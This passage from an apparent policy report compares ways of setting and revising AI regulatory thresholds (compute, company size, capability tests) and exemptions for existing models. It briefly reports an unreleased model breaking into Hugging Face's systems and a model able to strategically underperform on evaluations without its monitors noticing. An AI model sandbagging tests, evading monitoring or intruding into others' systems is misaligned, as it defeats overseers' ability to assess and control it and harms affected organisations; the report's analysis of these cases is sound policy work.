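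Japan has used a relative standard for much longer, and in the opposite direction. Under its Top Runner programme, which began in 1999, the government sets efficiency targets for appliances and cars. A committee finds the most efficient product on sale in each category, allows for expected technical progress, and sets a target that manufacturers must meet, typically three to ten years later. The target applies to the sales-weighted average of a manufacturer's products in the category, so a firm can keep selling an inefficient model if it sells enough efficient ones. The efficiency of air conditioners rose by about two-thirds between 1997 and 2004, slightly more than the committee had expected.

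Top Runner avoids one common argument about standards, because a product already on sale proves that the target is achievable. Applying it to AI would mean choosing something worth copying, such as the best safeguards any developer uses. The largest training run would be a poor choice, because it shows what is possible but not whether anyone has made it safe. The programme is also not fully automatic, since the committee still chooses the categories, the allowance for progress and the deadline, and manufacturers take part in those discussions.

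The table compares the procedures. Its times start at a formal decision or proposal, so they exclude the months officials take to work out that a change is needed.

| Procedure | Who starts a change | Evidence required | Time | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's act | A legislator, perhaps on the department's advice | None that binds the legislature | About a year, or less for an urgency measure or special session | Either |
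| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | The energy secretary | A rulemaking, then a vote of Congress | No limit | Either |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | The Government Operations Agency, yearly | Compute of models likely to cause critical harm, federal thresholds, outside advice | One rulemaking | Either, though the $100 million test limits the effect of a reduction |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | State of the art | Three to six months after adoption | Either |
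| AI Diffusion Framework (rescinded) | Whoever publishes a stronger open model | A comparison of two models | None | Less control only |
| Top Runner | A government committee | Best product on sale, plus expected progress | Typically three to ten years | Stricter only |

### How far the line slips while people decide

The slippage formula gives the effect of each delay. Suppose a capability needs exactly 10^26 FLOP on the day somebody formally proposes a change. The next table shows how much it needs when the change takes effect, for two values of *a*, the yearly factor of algorithmic progress. The six months allowed for drafting a delegated act and the one month for a special session are guesses.

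| Procedure | Delay | Compute needed if a = 3 | If a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegated act, shortest objection period only | 3 months | 7.6 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^25 |
| California special session of one month | 4 months | 6.9 × 10^25 | 4.6 × 10^25 |
| Delegated act, extended objection period only | 6 months | 5.8 × 10^25 | 3.2 × 10^25 |
| Delegated act with drafting and the extended period | 12 months | 3.3 × 10^25 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
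| Ordinary California bill, from 7 December 2026 to 1 January 2028 | 13 months | 3.1 × 10^25 | 8.6 × 10^24 |
| From the veto of SB 1047 to the start of SB 53 | 15 months | 2.5 × 10^25 | 5.6 × 10^24 |

In the time it takes to pass an ordinary statute, the threshold therefore falls by about two-thirds at the slower rate and by more than nine-tenths at the faster one. The EU's threshold would fall at the same rates, from 10^25 to 5.8 × 10^24 over a six-month objection period at a = 3. This error is larger than the one the waiting period for computer exports caused in the 1990s, mainly because the delays are longer and algorithms improve faster than computers did.

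A legislature can allow for this by aiming ahead. If a change takes D years to take effect and the next one follows R years later, the threshold will stay at or below what the capability needs only if it starts no higher than

T = C0 / a^(D + R)

With a = 3 and a year for each, T is a ninth of C0. A legislature worried about a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP today would have to set the threshold at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If the change took three months and the next one followed a year later, it could set the threshold at about 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP instead. A fast procedure lets a legislature start with a higher threshold and cover fewer harmless models in the meantime. This gives companies that dislike agency discretion a reason to consider accepting it, since the alternative is a slow procedure with a large safety margin built in.

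All of this assumes that the threshold is meant to follow a capability. If the legislature only wants to watch the largest developers, a delay in raising the threshold mostly means that it covers too many developers, which wastes some staff time and annoys some companies. A threshold that is too low does much less harm than one that is too high, so a sensible procedure would make it quicker to lower the threshold than to raise it. The 1998 export law required a wait only for increases, which suited a control that Congress did not want the president to loosen too easily.

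### The dispute over 10^25

The most specific alternative to California's number comes from Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), published in June and intended mainly for the federal government. The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earn more than $500 million a year from AI, adjusted for inflation, or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. An agency would review the criteria at least once a year. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the same figures in the company's *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In December, Sam McCandlish repeated the call for 10^25 when he disclosed how little compute had gone into most Claude models.

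Lowering the threshold would, by itself, reach smaller developers, which is the obvious objection to doing it. Kumar and Manning's median forecast for the end of 2026 had about three times as many models above 10^25 FLOP as above 10^26. A training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $30 million to $90 million at realistic prices, which a well-funded start-up can pay.

Anthropic answers this objection with the size test. A start-up that spends $90 million on its only large training run and earns little falls outside the proposal, however capable its model is. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* also reports that the combined test would catch only a small number of companies. California added its revenue test for a similar reason, to spare smaller start-ups. The objection therefore fails against the proposal as written, but a developer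 could reasonably worry that a later legislature will keep the 10^25 threshold and drop the size test.

With the size test in place, the compute figure matters less than one would expect from the argument over it. A company that spends $1 billion a year on AI research can do a training run of 10^25 FLOP for less than a tenth of that amount. Most companies that pass the size test and train their own general-purpose models will therefore also pass the compute test. The compute test mainly excludes other kinds of business, such as those that earn a lot by selling products built on other companies' models.

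The two size tests also count different things. California counts the gross revenue of a company and its affiliates from all sources in the preceding calendar year, according to the National Law Review. A laboratory that has raised billions but has no sales yet would escape California's heavier duties, though it would meet Anthropic's spending test. A retailer with huge sales that trained one very large model would count as a large developer in California, but might fall outside Anthropic's test if it earned and spent little on AI. Using the previous year's revenue also delays California's duties for fast-growing companies. A developer whose revenue goes from $200 million in 2026 to $2 billion in 2027 would not owe the duties of a large developer until 2028.

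The choice between 10^25 and 10^26 matters most for duties that apply to each model, such as California's pre-release report, which would not apply to most of the 2026 Claude models if McCandlish is right. Anthropic's proposal would also narrow that gap through twice-yearly risk reports covering every model a developer offers to outsiders and any substantially riskier model it uses internally. A legislature could adopt that reporting requirement without changing the threshold and still learn about most of the models McCandlish described.

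Anthropic bases its 10^25 threshold on its "current understanding of training requirements for potentially dangerous models" and gives no calculation. The figure is plausible because models below 10^26 have reached the frontier. But it would not last, since threefold yearly progress closes the gap between 10^26 and 10^25 in about two years. If a bill passed in 2027 and took effect in January 2028, half of that time would already be gone. Anthropic accepts that the compute needed for a dangerous model may fall and suggests that a threshold based on capability may eventually make more sense.

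California's November report, as its supporters describe it, leaves the scope of any new law to the legislature. The Governor of California announced baseline standards that "all AI companies must follow", while Wiblin describes the same standards as binding on every large frontier AI company. The first reading might cover hundreds of companies and the second perhaps ten. The law's scope also affects the proposed power to order an emergency shutdown. If that power covered only models above 10^26 FLOP, the state could order a company to switch off one model but not a newer, more capable one trained with less compute. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a guide to implementing California's act, lists which companies to cover among the choices that will shape the state's oversight for years.

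California may not decide this alone, because New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version its legislature passed in June 2025 applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million of compute, and to models distilled from them at a cost of more than $5 million. Later amendments brought it closer to California's act, with a $500 million revenue test. If each state revises its numbers separately, a developer could count as large in one state but not in another.

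A federal law could remove that problem by overriding the states. Roll Call reports on a bill that would do this and require safety frameworks only from developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue. Congress would then set the only threshold, and a state that thought it too high could not set a lower one. Anthropic would accept this only if the federal regime were at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. That condition is fair, and it should probably also cover the clause for revising the threshold, because a strong federal law will be weaker in two years if its threshold stays fixed.

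### Size tests alone

Some people would drop the compute threshold altogether. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published an argument for *entity-based regulation*, in which a rule applies to a company because of its characteristics, such as spending more than a certain amount on AI research each year. The duties would concern how the company works more than any one of its models.

Anthropic took nearly this position a month later. Its first transparency proposal would have covered companies with about $100 million in annual revenue or about $1 billion in research or capital spending, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models*. The 2026 framework sets a much higher revenue threshold and adds the compute threshold.

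A test based only on a company's size has several advantages. Accountants and auditors already measure and check revenue and spending, so a regulator need not decide whether synthetic data or a distilled model's teacher counts toward a total. Better algorithms bring a company under a spending threshold only if it also spends less, and so far companies have used their savings to do more research. A size test also suits the dangers that arise inside a company before it releases anything, such as theft of its weights or automated research that gets out of control. A company developing several models at once has to manage those dangers for all of them together.

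The case against a company-size test is that danger depends on the model rather than on the size of its developer. LawAI, which publishes legal research on AI, argues that the distinctive features of foundation models come from the models themselves, while their developers vary considerably. A size test could cover a very large company that trains nothing dangerous and deliberately exempt a small one that publishes the weights of a model that thousands of people then misuse.

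*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by the working group that Newsom convened after his veto, criticised fixed thresholds as both too narrow and too broad, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s new roadmap for frontier AI policy*. According to Mondaq's *California AI Policy Report Outlines Proposed Comprehensive Regulatory Framework*, the report proposed combining measures of what a model can do, how many people use it and how risky it is, with thresholds that officials can update.

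Advocates of combining tests often don't say whether a rule should cover developers that meet all of the tests or any one of them. Anthropic's proposal requires both compute and size, and each added requirement exempts more developers, whereas if meeting any one test were enough, each added test would cover more. Only the second kind of rule could cover a small developer with a dangerous model, and it would have to include a test of the model's abilities.

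Company size alone seems good enough for setting company-wide duties for the next few years, because the companies that spend the most are still at the frontier. It is a poor basis for deciding which models need testing before release. A legislature could use a size threshold for company-wide duties and a model-based threshold for pre-release testing, so that a mistake in one number would not disable the whole law.

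### Flexibility and the fear of a targeted rule

Developers have good reason to prefer a threshold that is hard to change. A large training run takes months to plan and may cost hundreds of millions of dollars. If an agency can lower the threshold during the run, the developer may finish with duties it did not budget for. With a fixed threshold, the developer can know its duties before the run starts, and if the threshold is set in a statute, its investors can too.

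The bigger fear is that an official will move the number to cover or exempt a particular company. When only a few models are above a threshold, almost any change is a decision about identifiable companies. Suppose three companies have trained models with 4, 6 and 9 × 10^25 FLOP. A regulator who sets the threshold at 5 × 10^25 exempts the first company and covers the other two, and can call the change a technical adjustment. The 190,000 MTOPS limit on computer exports was written as a general rule but matched a product about to go on sale.

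Keeping the decision in a legislature does not remove this danger. SB 53's revenue test rose from $100 million to $500 million during negotiations with the bill's opponents, which benefited any developer with revenue between those figures. Lobbying over a statute is at least partly public, and legislators have to vote on the result. But a company that benefits from an outdated number can protect it by persuading one committee to do nothing, which is easier than persuading an agency that must act every year.

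Anthropic tries to address the fear by limiting the agency. Its framework calls for procedural, judicial and structural safeguards on rulemaking. For enforcement, it offers more specific options, such as making the agency go to court for any penalty, allowing it to act only on listed violations, and requiring it to hold equally capable models to the same standards. The last requirement could also apply to thresholds. A regulator that lowered the threshold to catch one developer would then have to explain why another developer's equally capable model remained below it.

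The statute can also limit the size of each move. For example, it could let an agency change the number once a year by no more than a factor of three, and require it to give six months' notice and publish the estimate of algorithmic progress behind the change. A company planning a run would then know the lowest threshold it could face when the run ended. Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress would require a change of about a factor of three a year, so the limit would constrain the agency only if methods improved faster. If they did, a power to designate individual models, with reasons and an appeal, could deal with the worst cases until the next yearly change.

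How much protection developers need depends on what the threshold triggers. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), considers mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. If a regulator wrongly covers a company under a transparency law, the company has to publish some documents. Under a law that allowed the state to cap research or order a shutdown, the company could lose a product or a year's lead through the same mistake. An agency can reasonably have wide discretion to move a threshold that triggers disclosure, but should have much less over one that triggers caps or shutdowns.

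Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* reports a related worry that a sharp threshold creates a regulatory cliff and gives companies a reason to stay just below it. Chip designers did this under the export controls. Unlike a chip designer, a developer that stops a training run at 9.9 × 10^25 FLOP gives up almost nothing, and the regulator learns nothing about the model. If the rule also applied to models already in use, regular small changes to the threshold would make this planning riskier, because a model just below the threshold one year could be well above it the next.

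## Thresholds set on capability instead of compute

A *capability threshold* covers a model based on what it can do, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without help. A model that can break into a well-protected browser is above the threshold whether its training took 10^26 FLOP or a tenth of that, so better training methods do not weaken the threshold as they would a compute threshold.

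Crowding is worse under a capability threshold, though, because the price of reaching a fixed capability falls much faster than the price of a fixed amount of compute. In the earlier illustrative figures, the price of reaching a fixed capability drops from $180 million to $3 million in three years. By then, a regulator that could name every developer above the threshold when the law began might no longer be able to do so.

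The extra models are as capable as the ones that worried the legislature, so their number alone is a poor reason to raise the threshold. Better defences would justify raising it. For example, if software makers fix most of the flaws that models at a certain level of ability can find, that level becomes less dangerous.

### From a described threat to a duty

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a policy for models that could cause severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a model rated *High* would significantly increase an existing danger, and one rated *Critical* could create a new kind of danger.

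In cybersecurity, a High model can automate attacks on reasonably protected targets, or automate finding and exploiting useful flaws. Without human help, a Critical model can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal.

Words such as "many" and "reasonably" leave a lot to judgement. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, calls the High cyber threshold vague and points out that models might greatly help human attackers before automating anything. This is a gap because a skilled team working ten times faster could do great damage even if the model still needed supervision.

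OpenAI first runs automated tests, and for each one it sets in advance a score that suggests the model may have crossed a threshold. Experts can then investigate further. Testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses, with its most capable settings and the best supporting software, because a determined attacker would try to get the same performance.

According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, the company's Astra model scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Astra might have seen some of those flaws in training, so OpenAI built another test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led trials, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control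 of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

The procedure needs a margin for abilities that the tests miss, and OpenAI treats every result as a lower bound on what a model can do. Even a model that fails all 20 tasks in a test could have a true success rate as high as 14 per cent on similar tasks, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A much lower rate would be enough for an attacker who can try hundreds of targets.

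OpenAI applied such a margin on 7 August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists the immediate consequences, including a pause in any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements. The company did not conclude that Astra was Critical until 1 September. Because the duties started when OpenAI could no longer show that Astra was below the threshold, they took effect 25 days earlier than if they had depended on that conclusion.

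OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, weighs the evidence and makes recommendations. Company leadership then decides, overseen by a board committee. A High rating requires safeguards before release, and a Critical rating also requires them during development. The 2025 text committed OpenAI to halt development until it had specified what would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but it was still rewriting it on 18 August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). By then it had paused some frontier training for two weeks, after another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. It restarted a large training run on 28 August. Four days later, it announced that it had rated Astra Critical and judged the safeguards sufficient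 for release.

The written rule called for a halt, but a delay of several weeks followed instead. The delay may have been long enough. But OpenAI was judging its own model by a standard it had been rewriting two weeks earlier, so outsiders had little to check the decision against.

### Who gets the help

Anthropic has defined its weapons thresholds partly by who could benefit from the model. The lower threshold covered models that could help people with a basic technical background. In March 2025 Anthropic added a higher one, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states. A model can cross the lower threshold without coming near the higher one, because a state programme already has experts who know most of what a novice needs to learn.

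Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could release a model with its ordinary safeguards only if the model was far enough from every threshold. Otherwise, Anthropic had to apply stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, and confirm in a further assessment that they were enough. It released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 in May 2025 because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the lower weapons threshold.

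The table sets that decision beside OpenAI's cyber ratings. The last row is from CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

| Date | Model | Developer's finding | What it triggered |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Could not rule out the lower weapons threshold | ASL-3 safeguards |
| February 2026 | OpenAI's first model treated as High in cyber | High | Safeguards before release |
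| 7 August 2026 | Astra | Could not rule out Critical | Pause in work that lacked stricter security |
| 1 September 2026 | Astra | Critical | Release two days later, with advanced cyber work limited to a small group of testers |
| 5 November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | Release to a small group of vetted customers |

OpenAI went from its first High cyber model to its first Critical one in about seven months. An ordinary California bill takes about 13 months to pass and take effect, so a legislature that waited for a model to reach High before writing rules for Critical would be too late.

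### Tests that drift

The wording of a capability threshold can stay the same while the test used to measure it changes. Once models score 100 per cent on a test, it can no longer distinguish a model slightly above the threshold from one far above it. Scores on a replacement test are not directly comparable, because 60 per cent on this summer's software flaws might show more or less skill than 60 per cent on last year's. To keep the threshold at the same level, a regulator would have to run some older models on the new test and work out which scores on the two tests correspond.

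Small tests are also noisy. On a test with 20 tasks, a score of 50 per cent has a standard error of about 11 percentage points, so two equally good models could easily score on opposite sides of a pass mark.

Testers also learn to get more out of the same model. The model in the earlier break-in example scores 10 per cent if testers allow one attempt and 90 per cent if they allow 22. Better tools and instructions can have a similar effect, so an unchanged model may be below the threshold in March and above it by September. OpenAI accepts this and promises to reassess its evaluations as techniques improve. A law would need to specify how often developers must repeat the tests, and on which models.

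Deliberate underperformance would cause the opposite error. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra could strategically underperform on tests without its monitors noticing. OpenAI had mostly instructed the model to evade monitoring in the experiments, so the results are much better evidence of what Astra can do than of what it does unprompted. The framework's remedy is to use a conservative upper bound on the model's true score, but that bound is hard to calculate when nobody knows how much the model is underperforming.

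A capability rule also covers only the abilities it lists. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in 2025, replacing mandatory tests for the risk of spreading disinformation with voluntary ones, as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. A model can now become more persuasive without crossing any threshold in the framework. A compute threshold would still cover such a model if it were large enough, because compute thresholds do not depend on anyone having foreseen the danger.

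### When a competitor releases first

OpenAI's framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. Fortune reported criticism of the clause from Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, and others.

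Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, and the July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* argues that admitting such constraints is better than keeping commitments the company won't follow, though the benefit depends on how Anthropic applies the new policy and how others react. The admission is useful to legislators because it shows that a voluntary threshold may bind a company only while it is well ahead of its competitors.

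The argument for these clauses is that only added risk matters. If anyone can already get dangerous help from an unprotected model, refusing the same help elsewhere prevents little harm, but it still slows legitimate users and drives customers away from the careful company. If those customers move to the careless company, strict safeguards could increase the total risk.

The usual reply is that each release then lowers the standard for the next. Suppose a rule accepts any model that adds no more than one percentage point to the yearly chance of a disaster, compared with what is already available. Ten releases that each add one point would all pass, though together they would add ten points. If the rule instead measured from a baseline fixed before the first release, the second would fail.

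OpenAI fixes the baseline for some of its thresholds. It measures a model's help with biological weapons against the tools available in 2021, so later releases do not make the High threshold harder to reach. Its safeguards can still change, because a competitor clause lets OpenAI weaken them in response to another developer, as long as they stay stronger than that developer's. Two companies that both followed this clause could not cause each other to weaken their safeguards, since each would have to stay above the other. But a third company with no such policy could cause both to weaken theirs, and the least careful developer would then set the standard for everyone.

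The added-risk argument is also much stronger for misuse than for accidents. OpenAI requires safeguards against people who would misuse Astra and against Astra taking harmful actions on its own. A rival's release gives malicious users another option, which may make the first kind of safeguard less valuable. But it doesn't make Astra less likely to break into somebody's network on its own, so it is not a good reason to relax the second kind. A law modeled on OpenAI's clause should distinguish between the two kinds of safeguard, which the clause does not do.

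### A classified threshold

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* links the order to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which in April had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers.

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the order published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process that measures the cyber abilities of AI models and sets the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) makes that determination after consulting other officials.

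A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and the developer and government can choose those partners together. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Tom's Hardware. Taking part is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using this section of it to create a mandatory licence or approval.

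The order contains no compute figure and no schedule for revising the threshold. The agencies must "maintain" the process, so they can presumably move the threshold at any time without telling the public. The threshold would not cover a model with dangerous biological knowledge but modest hacking skills.

Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House said it had met the August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained or when companies would start using it. Politico's sources, cited in Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, said only top-tier American products would go through the vetting. By September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy, according to Hale (2026) in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*.

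The government has decent reasons to keep the test questions secret. Developers could otherwise train models on them, and foreign governments could learn which abilities American officials consider most useful. Hiding the threshold as well is harder to defend. OpenAI and Anthropic discussed the framework with the White House, but a smaller company that has never dealt with the NSA may not know that it should ask. As training gets cheaper, more of the developers above the threshold will be smaller companies without those contacts.

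De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, notes that export controls have combined published thresholds with classified assessment methods for decades. She proposes a public screen based on compute or capability, backed by classified tests. She also doubts that the arrangement is as voluntary as it looks, since an export control order had shut down Anthropic's frontier models for 19 days that summer. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned that the government could use its role in choosing partners against companies in conflict with the administration. A published threshold would make favouritism easier to spot, though it would not remove that danger.

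### Open models as a clock

A legislature could write the added-risk argument into the threshold, as the AI Diffusion Framework did for exports of model weights. Suppose a law required safeguards only for abilities that no open-weight model had. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that open-weight models trail the leading models by about four months. At that pace, if a closed model with a new hacking ability were released on 1 January, the law would stop requiring safeguards for it around 1 May. With the eight-month gap that CAISI measured for DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the requirement would last until September.

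If developers release r such models a year and the lag is g months, the law covers about r × g / 12 of them at any time. With twelve releases a year and a four-month lag, it covers about four models, however cheap training becomes. The lag for a particular ability may differ from the average, so somebody would still have to test the open models before lifting the duties.

This rule protects a period when defenders can use a new ability before most attackers have it. That period is valuable in cybersecurity. OpenAI says its researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity, and Mozilla has begun to release fixes. Four months may be enough to protect a browser that updates itself, but probably not hospital equipment that its owner updates once a year. In biology, four months helps very little, because nobody can develop a vaccine and distribute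 it to millions of people that fast.

After that, the rule no longer controls closed models, even though regulators could still influence them. As with the export rule, whoever publishes a strong open model ends everyone else's duties, even if most users would have stayed with closed models that refuse harmful requests.

### Compute to select, capability to decide

A law can use both kinds of threshold for different purposes. Heim and Koessler's proposal, like De Mooy's, would use an easily measured quantity to choose which models to test, then use the test results to set the duties.

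California's act already works somewhat like this. Its compute and revenue tests select the large developers, and each company's own capability levels determine what it does about each model. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a document explaining how its practices, which are based on its Preparedness Framework, fit California's act and the EU's code of practice. *Trust but Verify* describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while government bodies check their claims. But a company can also rewrite its levels. The state could prevent that by writing the capability thresholds into law or having an agency set them.

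| Design | What selects a model | What sets its duties | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute only | Training compute | Training compute | Misses capable models trained cheaply |
| Executive Order 14409 | The developer's decision to take part | A classified cyber threshold | Developers can stay away |
| California's act | Compute, plus revenue for the heavier duties | Largely the developer's own framework | The developer can change its levels |
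| Compute screen with official tests | Training compute | A capability threshold set by the state | Models below the screen escape testing |

A compute screen still goes out of date as models need less compute to reach the same capability, so someone has to keep lowering it. But setting it too low imposes less of a burden than setting a full compute threshold too low, because a harmless model only has to be tested. By Kumar and Manning's median forecast, screening at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26 would add only about 50 models in total by the end of 2026, and automated tests could probably clear most of them.

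Compute can also determine when to test. The model that broke into Hugging Face was unreleased, so a single test just before release would have come too late. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before release. A law could go further and require a test each time a run's total compute doubles. A developer starting at 10^25 FLOP would test four times before reaching 10^26, at 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10^25.

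The screen would still miss small models with dangerous abilities. A second rule could catch some of them by requiring developers to submit a model for the full tests if it exceeds a published benchmark score. The regulator would have to replace that benchmark whenever models saturated it. It would also have to require developers to run the benchmark, since otherwise they could avoid the full tests by never measuring their model's score.

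## Which systems count as existing, and when a change makes them new

Any new threshold, whether on compute or on ability, covers some models already on the market when it takes effect. Their developers usually want an exemption, because they trained those models under the old rule and a finished model costs more to change than a planned one. Legislators also have a reason to agree, since exempting existing models reduces lobbying against the bill and leaves the stricter duties to companies that don't exist yet and can't object.

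A cut-off date leads to unequal treatment of similar models and a rush to release before the date. Rushing is easier in AI than in heavy industry. A power company can't finish a plant to beat a deadline a few months away, but an AI developer can often release a preview of an unfinished model within weeks.

### Who should bear the risk of a new law

The case for exemption often starts from reliance, the idea that people who planned around the old rule deserve protection when it changes. Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, argued that uncertainty about what a government will do is much like any other uncertainty. Governments normally let companies bear the risk of market shifts, which gives companies a reason to plan for them. He concluded that letting companies bear the effects of legal change also seems more efficient than government relief. For example, a developer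 that expects no exemption has more reason to keep good records of its training data, in case a later law requires them, than one that can count on an exemption.

Kaplow (2003), in *Transition Policy*, also calls the reliance argument circular. Companies know that laws change, so they can reasonably rely on an exemption only if governments already tend to grant them. In his example, an investment pays out evenly over 30 years, and a tax change after the first year affects 29 years of returns even if it applies only to the future. An AI law that spares past conduct can likewise take away most of the value of a model released the month before. Kaplow doesn't recommend any one transition rule, and he warns that readers have sometimes ignored the qualifications in his earlier work.

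Companies can plan for legal change only if they can absorb the loss or insure against it. Shavell (2014), in *Risk Aversion and the Desirability of Attenuated Legal Change*, found that such insurance is largely unavailable because a new law causes losses for many companies at once. He concluded that legal changes should generally be milder than they would otherwise be. A large AI company can pay for a new test out of its budget, but a start-up with one product may not survive withdrawing it. This seems a better reason to give small developers more time than to exempt anyone permanently.

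*Tax Transitions, Opportunistic Retroactivity* goes further, arguing that guaranteed grandfathering is the efficient policy for certain tax changes. Such a guarantee makes most sense when the government wanted to encourage the investment, as with a tax credit. It is harder to justify for an AI model that a government simply had not yet regulated.

### When exemption is efficient

The cost of altering finished things is a stronger argument than reliance. Shavell (2008), in *On Optimal Legal Change, Past Behavior, and Grandfathering*, turns it into a test. Suppose a company has already bought a safety device and the law now favours a better one. The company would have to pay the full price of the new device, but the public would gain only the improvement over the old one. An exemption is efficient when

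c + t − m − s > (p_old − p_new) × h

Here c is the cost of the new precaution, and t is the extra cost of fitting it to something that already exists. Keeping the old precaution costs m, and selling it would bring in s. The probability of harm is p_old with the old precaution and p_new with the new one, and h is the size of the harm.

In Shavell's example, an accident would cost $700,000 and the old device leaves a 7 per cent chance of one. A new device costs $20,000 and lowers the chance to 5 per cent. Replacing the old device would reduce the expected harm by $14,000, which is less than the $20,000 price, so the company should keep what it has. A company starting now has no device and should buy the new one. But if the old device costs $9,000 to maintain, replacing it costs only $11,000 more than keeping it, so the company should replace it and exempting the old device is no longer worthwhile.

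The test supports exemption only for lasting precautions. Checking a tank for leaks costs the same each year whether the tank is old or new, so Shavell would apply a new inspection rule to both. The same reasoning covers many duties in AI laws. Testing a two-year-old model for hacking ability, or monitoring it for misuse, costs about as much as doing the same for a new model.

A duty that a developer must carry out during training can cost far more to apply to an existing model than to a new one. Suppose, using invented figures, that leaving dangerous biology texts out of the training data adds $1 million to the cost of a new model, while retraining an existing model without them would cost $60 million. If the measure prevents $20 million of expected harm in either model, the law should require it only for new ones. If testing either model costs $1 million and prevents $5 million of expected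 harm, the law should require the test for both. A legislature should therefore decide separately for each duty whether to exempt existing models.

Developers trained many existing models before any AI safety law applied to them. In Shavell's framework, this weakens the case for exempting those models from a new rule. If a company took no earlier precaution, the new one brings its full benefit, so only a high transition cost t can justify an exemption.

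Shavell also expects exemptions to attract companies into a harmful activity early, so that they can qualify. He would therefore grant fewer exemptions than the basic test suggests. Regulators rarely know each company's costs, so a regulator that exempts a whole industry because the average transition cost is high will exempt some companies that could have complied cheaply.

### What counts as an existing system

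An exemption for "existing systems" has to name the thing it protects. In AI there are at least five candidates:

| Exempt thing | What stays outside the rule | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A trained model | One set of weights, as it stood on the cut-off date | Developers can update the weights without changing the name |
| A product line | Every version sold under the same name | New models inherit the exemption |
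| A training run in progress | The model it produces | Developers can start early and extend the run |
| A stock of chips | Every model trained on those chips | One stock can train many generations of models |
| A developer | All its models, including future ones | New competitors bear duties that older companies do not |

Exempting a single trained model is the narrowest choice and usually the best. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet became more capable over three successive versions, so exempting the product line would have covered the improved versions as well as the original. Exempting a developer would cover every improvement it ever makes.

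A training run in progress is the hardest case. The developer may have already spent most of the money, but it hasn't released anything customers depend on and can still schedule tests before release. It deserves protection from new rules about how training must begin, such as a duty to get approval first, but has a much weaker claim to skip tests it could run after training.

Whether a system counts as existing also depends on which event the law uses to date it. Suppose a developer begins training a model in January, finishes in June, releases it in the US in July and releases it in the EU in September. With a cut-off date of 2 August, the model is exempt if the law uses the start of training, the end of training or the first release anywhere, but new if the law uses the first release in the EU. The EU's AI Act uses "placing on the market", which it defines as first making a system or model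 available on the EU market.

A release date is public, whereas often only the developer knows when training began. But developers can easily bring a release forward to qualify for an exemption. A legislature can prevent this by setting the cut-off before the day it announces the exemption. Systems released between the two dates would then count as new, which is harsh if the duties are expensive but reasonable if they only require a test.

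### Article 111 of the EU's AI Act

Article 111 postpones some duties and grants open-ended exemptions. The EU amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The table is based on Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's comparison of the old and new text.

| System | On the EU market or in service before | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
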